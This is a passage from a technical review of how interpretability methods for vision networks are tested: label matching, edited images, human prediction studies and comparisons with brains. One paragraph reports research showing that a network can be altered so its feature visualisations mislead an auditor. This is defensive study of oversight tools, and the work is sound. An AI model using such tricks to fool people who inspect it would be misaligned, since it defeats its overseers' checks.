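Fel and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own method. Their blocks fit curves well because a curve's angle varies smoothly within a small space. They suspect that applying the blocks directly to language would be the same kind of mistake as applying an ordinary SAE to curves, because the data's structure would again differ from what the method assumes.

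## Units and latents tested against labelled and edited images

Some features, such as dog fur, are hard to draw with a program, but people can label them in photographs, and those labels can serve as an answer key. Researchers look for a unit or latent that is active when a label applies, and score how well the two agree. Because the two may agree for the wrong reason, some researchers also edit the pictures and check that the unit or latent responds to the change.

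### Units and labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the units of convolutional networks with labelled pixels. They merged five collections of labelled images into one that covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across all the images. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and marked the area $M_k$ above the threshold. If $L_c$ is the area that people labelled as concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the *intersection over union* (IoU), summed over the pictures:

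$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}.$$

The score is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This seems very low, but even the train, dog and house units they showcase on the project's website score only 0.29, 0.22 and 0.14. Scores are low partly because of the threshold that determines which pixels a unit marks. If dogs filled 5% of the labelled area, a unit that marked only 0.5% of it could score at most 0.1, even if every marked pixel were on a dog.

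Bau and colleagues checked the names that this procedure gave to AlexNet units by showing raters 15 highlighted pictures per unit and asking whether the name described most of them. They counted only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% and 82%. The researchers blame the list of labels, which had too few suitable colours and textures for the early layers. The procedure can only assign names from its list, so a unit that detects something else will score badly even if it does so consistently.

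With over a thousand concepts to choose from, some units might match a label by luck. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the units' axes. The last convolutional layer of their AlexNet has 256 units, so its output at each location is a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to this space, which made each new axis a mixture of all the old units. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network, $g$, can simply undo it:

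$$g\big(f(x)\big)=g'\big(Qf(x)\big),\qquad\text{where } g'(r)=g(Q^{\mathsf T}r).$$

After the rotation, the axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations had smaller effects. Earlier work had found no difference between single units and random mixtures of units, but this result was evidence that training had aligned some features with units. Rotation is also a demanding control, because a rotated layer, unlike a randomised one, keeps everything the network has learned. But this layer has a ReLU, so the result gives no reason to expect the same in a language model's residual stream.

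### Written descriptions and how to score them

Many later methods describe a unit in free text instead of choosing from a list. Researchers often check these descriptions against the pictures that activate the unit most, as Bau and colleagues did. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this check leaves out by switching off each unit of an ImageNet classifier in turn and recording the change in the classifier's accuracy and loss on 50,000 photographs. The 15 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 100 for 1.5%.

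Those 15 photographs were still nearly nine times as influential as average ones, and some of the remaining total must come from tiny effects on thousands of pictures. But weaker activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so checking only the top pictures would support the description "skiing" and miss the response to dog-like animals. The Circuits researchers had avoided this mistake with their curve detectors by sampling every level of activation.

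In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) instead used an image generator to make pictures from a unit's description. They compared the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. Their main score, the AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the photograph does, with 0.5 expected by chance.

They first tried this on the output units of four classifiers, where the training labels define what each unit should detect. The correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three methods for describing units deeper inside six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had averages from 0.73 to 0.96, though INVERT had some advantage because it chooses descriptions by their AUC. The third method, MILAN, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. It often wrote descriptions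 such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw, and this may explain some of its low scores.

Descriptions can also be tested on artificial units built to have known selectivity. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) presents MAIA, an AI agent that designs and runs experiments on a unit before describing it. Its developers tested it on artificial units and on units from trained networks, and found its descriptions comparable to those of human experts. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, they checked descriptions of the real units by how well they predicted behaviour on unseen data. Like hand-written networks, the artificial units are limited to what their designers could write down, and real units may not be so easy to describe.

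Running experiments on every unit is also expensive. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for an SAE with thousands of latents, but affordable once a researcher has narrowed them to a handful.

### Scores that fail simple checks

By then, researchers had scored descriptions of units in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 existing methods, some for images and some for text, all compare a unit's activations on a set of inputs with how well the description fits each input. The methods differ mainly in the inputs, who or what judges the fit, and the formula for the comparison.

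They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to pets. Suppose the test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

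People who see only the activating pictures are measuring the first column, so they would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". A test on generated pictures is closer to measuring the second column. Every generated dog would activate the unit, so "dog" would look as good as "pet". Only the IoU distinguishes the correct label, "pet", from both alternatives.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. In one, they randomly removed half of a correct description's positive labels, which made the description too specific. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, which made it too general. A good formula should give the altered description a lower score than the correct one. They tried 18 formulas on units from image and language models, and a formula passed if it did this for more than 90% of the units in every test.

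Five formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which is designed for rare categories. The share of activating inputs that fit the description never detected the added labels. Both scores that Kopf and colleagues used penalized overly specific descriptions too little. Their own check had missed this because it used random labels, which are so wrong that nearly any formula would detect them.

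Most of the failures occur because, when a unit is rarely active, some scores barely penalize a description that is too broad. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and a description fits exactly those inputs. If the description also fitted an equal number of other inputs, it would still agree with the unit on 99.9% of all inputs, so a score based on accuracy would barely change, but the IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5. This problem is especially serious for SAE latents because they are designed to be active rarely.

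Tests in which a language model predicts a unit's activations from a description of the unit often have the same fault. Researchers commonly score the predictions by their correlation with the real activations and, to save money, take half the test passages from those that activate the unit most. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, correlation passed both checks, but with the cheaper sample it detected added labels for only about 60% of units.

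They also tested the formulas on units whose correct description was known, such as output units. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while the version using a sample that takes less work scored 0.66. These averages cover both images and text. The formulas' faults come from the arithmetic of rare events, so there is good reason to expect a formula that fails on images to fail on text too. This doesn't apply to the methods that write the descriptions, because their success depends on what the network has learned.

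### Matching latents to attributes

Klotz and colleagues used two sets of labelled photographs to evaluate whole SAEs. They trained four SAE designs, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents, on the final class-token vectors of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. One set of photographs shows birds, with labels for 312 attributes such as head colour or breast pattern. The other, COCO, shows everyday scenes, with labels for 80 kinds of object.

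They treated each latent as simply on or off for each photograph. If a latent is on in $n_l$ photographs, an attribute is present in $n_a$, and both are true of $n_{la}$, their agreement is

$$F_1=\frac{2n_{la}}{n_l+n_a}.$$

SAEs often split one concept among several latents, none of which would score well alone. So besides finding the single latent with the highest $F_1$ for each attribute, Klotz and colleagues built small groups of latents. They pick the latent that best matches the attribute, set aside the photographs it covers, and look for another latent that matches the rest. They count a group as on if any of its latents is on, and stop adding latents when $F_1$ no longer improves or the group has three members.

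Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast, and one latent is active on 60 of them and on no other photographs. Its $F_1$ is $120/160=0.75$. If a second latent adds 30 of the remaining 40 and 10 photographs that don't show a striped breast, the group has an $F_1$ of $180/200=0.90$. Groups did better than single latents for all four designs.

The procedure suits a concept that the SAE has split into varieties, such as dark stripes and pale stripes. It is less suitable for an example that Klotz and colleagues use to motivate it, a striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and one for the belly. That group should count as on only if both latents are on, but the procedure would also count it as on for a plain belly or a striped wing.

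Larger dictionaries contain more latents that could match an attribute by chance, and the scores of untrained SAEs rose with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Every SAE still scored well below a linear classifier trained to read each attribute directly from the same vectors.

### Pictures that differ in one attribute

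A latent can match a label well without detecting the labelled object. Klotz and colleagues found the latent in a large dictionary that best matched "sports ball". The four pictures that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball, so the latent may detect courts and players instead. Removing the ball from pictures while leaving the court in place would show whether the latent responds to the ball.

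They made such pairs with an image-editing model. For the birds, they changed one attribute at a time, for instance a solid breast to a spotted one, which gave 2,933 pairs. For the everyday scenes, they removed every instance of one kind of object, such as umbrellas or cars, which gave 2,534 pairs. They did not add objects because the results would often have looked unrealistic.

Each bird edit adds one attribute and removes another. The group of latents matched to an attribute changes by $+1$ if the edit switches it on, $-1$ if the edit switches it off, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average these changes over all the pairs and calculate

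$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

If the groups for added attributes change by $+0.55$ on average and those for removed attributes by $-0.40$, the score is $0.55-(-0.40)=0.95$. A perfect score is 2 for the birds but only 1 for the scenes, because $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero by definition for the scenes. A score of 0.95 would therefore be middling for the birds but almost perfect for the scenes.

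To check the scores, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Both the matching score and the edit score were clearly lower for these controls, and the edit score was almost zero. Three existing measures did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from the controls. The measure of how similar a latent's activating images are to each other hardly changed. The measure that trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes separated them on the scenes but not on the birds. The measure of whether the SAE keeps similar pictures close together was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

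The two scores based on labels and edits therefore succeeded where several scores that use neither failed. But an untrained SAE is easy to beat. The partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models came much closer to normal ones, so they would be a harder test of these two scores.

Label-match scores and edit scores were often best at different dictionary sizes. On the birds, the TopK design matched labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but its edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, three of the four designs also matched labels better with larger dictionaries, but their edit scores eventually fell. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which trains a series of nested dictionaries. Its edit score was best at 2,048 latents, though its scores on the scenes were lower overall. The decline in edit scores was milder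 on DINOv2 than on CLIP. Across all the SAEs, label-match scores predicted edit scores on the birds but hardly at all on the scenes.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their results are less useful for choosing the size of a language-model SAE, which can have many times the 4,096 latents of their largest dictionary. There may also have been too few bird photographs for the larger dictionaries, since two designs reconstructed new vectors less accurately as they grew, which suggests overfitting. The warning that a latent can match a label without responding to it applies more generally, because it isn't specific to images.

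### When the editor changes something else

These tests assume that only one thing changes in each pair of images. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag suspicious edits and reviewed the flagged pairs by hand. For the scenes, they also reviewed all 2,504 unflagged pairs and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. For the birds, they rechecked only a sample of the unflagged pairs and rejected 10.7% of that sample, so roughly one in ten of the remaining bird edits may be faulty.

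They also measured how often an edit switched on or off the latents for attributes it was supposed to leave alone. This happened to 12% of the unrelated groups for the scenes and 21% for the birds. They consider this low enough to show that the edit scores aren't due to latents changing indiscriminately. But the measurement can't distinguish between the editor changing more than it should have and the latents responding to more than their attribute.

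The subtraction in the score gives some protection against traces left by the editor. If the editor added a faint texture that switched on some latents everywhere and raised both averages by 0.1, the bird score in the example would still be $0.65-(-0.30)=0.95$. The scenes lack this protection because they involve only removals, so if the editor's traces tended to switch latents off, that would count as a correct response. Passing pictures through the editor without asking for a change would show how large this effect is.

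There is a little evidence that networks respond slightly differently to generated pictures than to real photographs. Kopf and colleagues found that output units were somewhat more active for generated pictures of their class, though the difference was small compared with the variation among classes. This matters less in their test, where pictures are generated from both the right and wrong descriptions, than it would in a test where an image editor leaves traces in only one picture of each pair.

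### Collages with a known list of objects

Researchers can compose pictures themselves instead of editing existing ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made twelve sets of collages for *Archetypal SAE*. Each set had its own collection of 9 to 20 objects, such as gems, birds or watches, and every collage contained four of them. The researchers ran the collages through four image networks and trained an SAE on the activations for each set, giving it as many latents as the collection had objects.

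In the ideal result, each object has its own latent. For each object $j$, they searched for the latent $i$ and threshold $\lambda$ that best predicted whether the object was in the picture:

$$\text{accuracy}_j=\max_{i,\lambda}\;P\big((z_i>\lambda)=y_j\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of the latent and $y_j$ is whether the object is present. Standard SAEs averaged between 0.80 and 0.83. Older techniques such as independent component analysis did about as well. The SAE design that the paper introduces, in which every direction must be an average of real activations, scored between 0.95 and 0.96. A looser version of it scored between 0.94 and 0.96.

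These scores overstate performance, because a latent that never activates would score well above zero. With $c$ objects and four in each picture, any given object is absent from a share $1-4/c$ of the pictures, so such a latent would score about 0.56 with 9 objects and 0.80 with 20. If the twelve sets were spread evenly over that range, its average would be about 0.71. Standard SAEs would then have closed about a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and the new design more than four fifths. On this reading, the new design's advantage is larger than it appears from the raw scores, and the standard SAEs did poorly even though the task was easy and they were given the correct number of latents.

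Standard SAEs had also done poorly on artificial activations. The collages are closer to practice because their activations come from real networks, but unlike with artificial activations, the experimenters can't be sure what the true features are. They know which gems are in the picture, but not whether the network represents each gem separately. It might instead represent red stones and faceted stones, and an SAE that found those two features would lose points despite being right about the network.

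### Features nobody labelled

The same objection applies to every test in which people supply the list of concepts. A low score can mean that the method failed or that the network uses features that aren't on the list. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes tools that search a network only for the concepts their users expect.

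Such features are easy to find. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one latent that was active on the shadows of dogs, another on the edges of petals, and a third on barbers but not their customers. Few lists of labels would include any of these, but they aren't alien to people, who could name them once they had seen the pictures.

Some of the low scores have more ordinary explanations. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, but three of the four top birds had the orange on their undersides, so they were scored as wrong. Another group, for striped breasts, lost credit for a mislabelled striped bird. The SAE itself failed only in the third case, where none of the top pictures for "purple underparts" showed them, probably because such birds were too rare in the training photographs.

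The linear classifier provides some evidence that the labels are not the whole problem. It predicted the attributes from the same vectors far better than any SAE latent or group of latents did, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs had not isolated. The objection could still hold, because the network may not use that information in the form the classifier found. Either way, someone checking whether a bird model represents striped bellies, or whether a language model represents a particular kind of deceit, would have found no latent for it.

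Dreyer and colleagues try to find the unlisted features directly. They take the images that activate each unit most and represent the unit by the average of those images' vectors from CLIP or a similar model. They compare this average with the vectors for concepts the network should use and concepts it should not. Units that resemble neither group count as unexpected, and a person can inspect them. This narrows the search, but it relies on another network to detect what is unusual. CLIP learned from captions, so it may match a feature that has no name to the nearest concept that people write about.

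Researchers can also test SAE latents against a network's own weights, which doesn't require human labels for each picture. The last layer of a classifier has one direction for each class, and the network certainly uses it, because the class score is calculated from it. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the nearest SAE direction matched each class direction, where 1 is a perfect match. For a vision transformer, a standard SAE averaged between 0.13 and 0.29, depending on dictionary size. The looser version of their own design reached 0.50. For one convolutional network, the standard SAE stayed at 0.17 whether it had 512 latents or 32,000.

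Alien features can't fully explain those numbers, because the directions are known to matter to the network. But a sound SAE could still score below 1 if it represented a rabbit through its ears, face and paws, which together produce the rabbit score. The new design may also have a built-in advantage, since averages of real activations could easily point towards whole classes.

Labels are therefore better at confirming a feature than at ruling one out. If a group of latents matches an attribute, activates when an editor adds that attribute to an image and doesn't respond to other edits, it is hard to see what else the latents could be detecting. If nothing matches, the cause could be the SAE, the label or the way the network divides up birds, so a failure on an incomplete list of labels is weaker evidence against a method than a match is for it.

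## Tests of whether people can predict what a unit does

With labels, researchers can only test for features that someone has thought to label. They can instead show people images that strongly activate a unit and ask them to predict its response to a new image. This test needs no list of concepts, because the network's own activations provide the right answer. People can also judge a photograph quickly, so one study can collect tens of thousands of predictions.

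The usual design is a *forced choice*. Participants see nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it least, then decide which of two new photographs excites it strongly. A participant who guesses at random will be right about 50% of the time.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this design to measure how much feature visualisations help. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 units of InceptionV1. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were feature visualisations, and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers meant as a simple baseline. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants also did better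 with photographs when they saw only one example, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for feature visualisations.

Photographs had an advantage because the new pictures were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues considered this fair, because the aim is to explain how units respond to natural pictures. Feature visualisations should be better at showing what causes a response, since a photograph also contains many irrelevant details. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested this by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of a picture. People were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% of the time without any examples. Other kinds of example helped about as much as feature visualisations.

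Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the forced-choice test to 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 7 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Of the more than 130,000 responses collected, 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network, so larger networks and training sets had not made units easier to understand. Scores were slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1.

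These scores came from the easiest test, in which the new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the new photographs slightly less extreme, accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. They argue that the units did not respond to something different at lower activations, because the activations tapered off smoothly. But this doesn't rule out a change, because the unit that responded to skiing when strongly active and to dog-like animals when less active could also have had a smooth distribution.

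### Feature visualisations that mislead

People may do badly with feature visualisations because the images are hard to read, but the images can also misrepresent what a unit does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered InceptionV1 so that the visualisations of its output units showed images of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa or the image belonging to another class. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, another convolutional network, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical images without any loss of accuracy. A company could therefore mislead an auditor who relied on feature visualisations to check its network.

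Most developers have no reason to do this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good visualisation of the "cat" output should activate the earlier layers much as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated

$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}},$$

where each $r$ is an average correlation between the activations for two images. The images are a visualisation and a photograph of its class for $r_{\text{vis}}$, two photographs of the same class for $r_{\text{same}}$, and photographs of different classes for $r_{\text{diff}}$. The result is 1 if the visualisation is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than a picture of a pizza is. It stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

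This is a serious problem for visualisations of output units, because the middle layers already respond to parts of objects. It is less serious for the curve detectors, because they have only a few layers beneath them and tests with drawn curves had independently confirmed that they detect curves.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well we can predict a unit's outputs from its extremes. Suppose we know only which inputs give a unit its highest output, $f_{\max}$, and its lowest, $f_{\min}$. If we guess the midpoint for every other input, we are never wrong by more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no other guess can guarantee a smaller error. Another unit could have the same extremes but behave differently in between, so a guess that is close for one would be far off for the other.

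Borowski's participants did learn something from extreme images, so real units are more regular than the worst case the proof covers. But the proof does not depend on the inputs being images. Although feature visualisation works poorly on text, researchers often describe a language-model latent from the passages that activate it most, and the same limit applies to those descriptions.

### Right answers by elimination

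The forced choice is also flawed, because a participant can answer correctly without knowing what the unit detects. If the images that activate a unit least all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, the participant can pick the other one. A few of Borowski's participants described this strategy in interviews.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people do without informative examples. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs show little or nothing about what the unit detects, so people should have done no better than guessing. Instead, 62 participants got 60.0% right for ResNet-50, and 46 got 53.6% right for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

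The original study had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and the transformer at 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, which left ResNet-50 with 23 points and the transformer with 27, so the ranking reversed. However, a network with a higher baseline also has less room to improve on it. As a share of the available room, the published scores become

$$\frac{0.83-0.600}{1-0.600}\approx0.58,\qquad \frac{0.80-0.536}{1-0.536}\approx0.57,$$

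which is practically a tie. The control therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but it isn't strong evidence for the opposite. The advantage of photographs over feature visualisations is safer, because it also appeared when Borowski and colleagues left out the least exciting images.

The flaw also affects an automated version of the test. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look to people. Its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human averages for whole networks and 0.80 with those for single units. They used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. The score rises with

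$$\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\big]+\big[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\big],$$

where $s$ is the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and a set of examples $E$, and the signs mark strongly and weakly exciting images. The second bracket is the corn strategy. It can be large even if the strongly exciting examples have nothing in common. The close match with human scores doesn't show that the program measures understanding, since people and program can take the same shortcut.

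Anyone who looks at the corn trial can see the shortcut, and checking it took only about a hundred participants a few minutes each. A similar shortcut would be much harder to notice in a test with eighteen passages of text. Even with pictures, the control came more than five years after the interviews.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. Participants saw a feature visualisation of an SAE latent, nine photographs that activated it and heatmaps of where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new photograph, or described in a sentence what it detected and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

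The latents came from six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are *supervised* models, which learned from labelled photographs. The other four are *foundation models*, trained on broad data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. All but ViT-S are about the same size. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three latents that mattered most to each model's classification. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks.

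They scored descriptions on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the photographs that activated the latent, where chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
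| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three interpretability measures. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well but that people can't easily understand, which would fit Joseph's worry about concepts without names. Models whose latents responded to small, confined areas did better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between this property and the pointing score.

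They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how capable a model is, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations with classification accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, and even a correlation of −0.77 with performance on another task wasn't statistically significant. The automated study of 835 networks did find a negative relationship, though it used a flawed score.

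Low scores could also result from problems with the SAEs. To check this, the researchers trained a second SAE for each model and found close matches for 50 to 84% of the original latents. When they counted only these latents, no model's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still had the highest scores.

A harder problem is that participants' pointing is scored against an attribution map. The map comes from RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and measures the effect, so a participant who understood a latent perfectly would lose points wherever RISE was wrong. Using the patches that activate the latent instead wouldn't solve this, because attention may have brought information into those patches from elsewhere in the picture.

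Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks using HSIC, another attribution method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, which isn't statistically significant for six models. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom. Like RISE, HSIC alters the input and measures the effect, so the two methods could share some errors. The agreement scores help here because they compare only people's words, though participants wrote them after seeing RISE heatmaps.

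The scoring of clicks also has an uneven baseline. Let $p$ be the share of a map's pixels that are no hotter than the clicked pixel, and $p_\mu$ the share no hotter than the map's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Colin and colleagues treat a score of 0.5, which a click on a pixel of average heat receives, as chance. But random clicks would score $0.75-p_\mu/2$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the average heat. This equals 0.5 only if half the pixels are below average. If the map has one small hot area and 80% of its pixels are below average, random clicks score 0.35. The bias probably works against models with confined latents, so it is unlikely to explain why those models did best.

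Participants might also have done well by just clicking on the main object, because the latents were chosen for their importance to classification. Repeating the pointing task with uninformative examples would show how much this strategy helps.

### Confidence without accuracy

People can quickly feel that they understand a latent after seeing nine similar photographs, even if they don't. DINOv2's latents received the highest confidence ratings of the six models, but DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the models, confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

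Borowski's participants were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with feature visualisations, so confidence is some evidence of understanding. But it was a poor guide to which model people understood best, and a researcher who browses latents and finds them clear has only that confidence as evidence.

### Cheaper ratings of descriptions

Crowdworkers can also check descriptions written by a program. They usually see only the images that activate a unit most, so they can't tell whether a description is too broad. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead asked crowdworkers which images fit a description, and correlated their answers with the unit's activations.

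Asking crowdworkers whether a description fits each of the 50,000 photographs would cost about $600 per description, and the answers would be poor because crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a description fitted only 50 of the photographs, a crowdworker would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

The researchers reduced the cost in two ways. They mostly showed photographs that excited the unit and that SigLIP judged to fit the description, then reweighted the results to correct for this selection. They also used Bayes' rule to combine answers. If 1% of photographs fit a description, one "yes" raises the probability that a photograph fits to only

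$$\frac{0.87\times0.01}{0.87\times0.01+0.13\times0.99}\approx0.06,$$

and a second "yes" raises it to 0.31. In the cheapest version, SigLIP's estimate for each photograph replaced the 1%. Together, these steps cut the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared five description methods on 100 units from each of two networks. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect all scored about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it is the only method fitted to the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect rely on language models and concentrate on the strongest activations. The researchers ran both with language models from 2024, so these methods may do better with newer ones.

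Some of the researchers had developed the two leading methods, and the winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP. But that version still came first on both networks when the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimates with the fixed 1%. In any case, a correlation of 0.19 is low even allowing for crowdworkers' mistakes, so the best short description leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

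### People and language-model latents

Tests of this kind began with text. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes a 2009 test of topic models, programs that sort words into themes, in which people had to spot the item that didn't belong. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) similarly asked people to find which of four highlighted examples didn't belong to the same concept as the others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) introduces two ways to score SAE latents without a written description, with either people or language models as judges. It also notes that earlier work found latents especially interpretable at their strongest activations. In the image tests, people likewise did best when the photographs were the most extreme.

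*SAEExplainer* (2026) comes closest to the forced choice. Three people read a description of a latent and chose which of two passages activated it. The two passages were similar in meaning, so knowing the general topic was not enough to rule out the wrong one. With the best description method, people chose correctly for an average of 43.67 of 50 latents.

That test collected far fewer responses than the 130,000 on images, and many other studies only ask raters for their opinion. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters judged whether individual latents from 81 SAEs had a single meaning, and rated three SAE designs about equally. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated interpretability from 0 to 100 and gave randomly chosen latents an average of 52.8. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) hid from its raters which SAE most of the latents came from.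 This prevents favouritism, but raters can still think they understand a latent when they don't. People's confidence didn't identify the most interpretable image models, so the similar ratings in *Jumping Ahead* may mean that the SAE designs are equally good or that ratings can't distinguish them.

Predictions are better evidence than ratings, but they need a measured baseline. Researchers could measure it by repeating the forced choice on text and giving people the description of an unrelated latent. About 200 answers would usually be enough to detect a baseline as high as the 60% that Colin and colleagues found for ResNet-50.

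## Comparisons with brains

Visual neuroscience provides a second source of answers for checking interpretability methods, because animals solve the same problem as vision models and physiologists have recorded from their visual neurons for about a century. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* traces much of this knowledge to Hubel and Wiesel, who found neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to edges at particular angles. *Simple* and *complex* cells differ in how much their responses change when the edge shifts slightly. This knowledge is also incomplete, because many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex, and the classical models often fail to predict how those neurons respond to natural pictures.

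When researchers already know what they hope to find, a method's output resembling a known type of cell is weak evidence for the method. A harder test is to use the method to predict something new about a neuron, then check the prediction against recordings from the animal.

### Sparse coding

The SAE descends from a theory of V1. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the idea that the cortex describes each picture using a few patterns from a large set. For an image patch $I$, their program looked for patterns $\phi_i$ and amounts $a_i$ that minimise

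$$E=\Big\lVert I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

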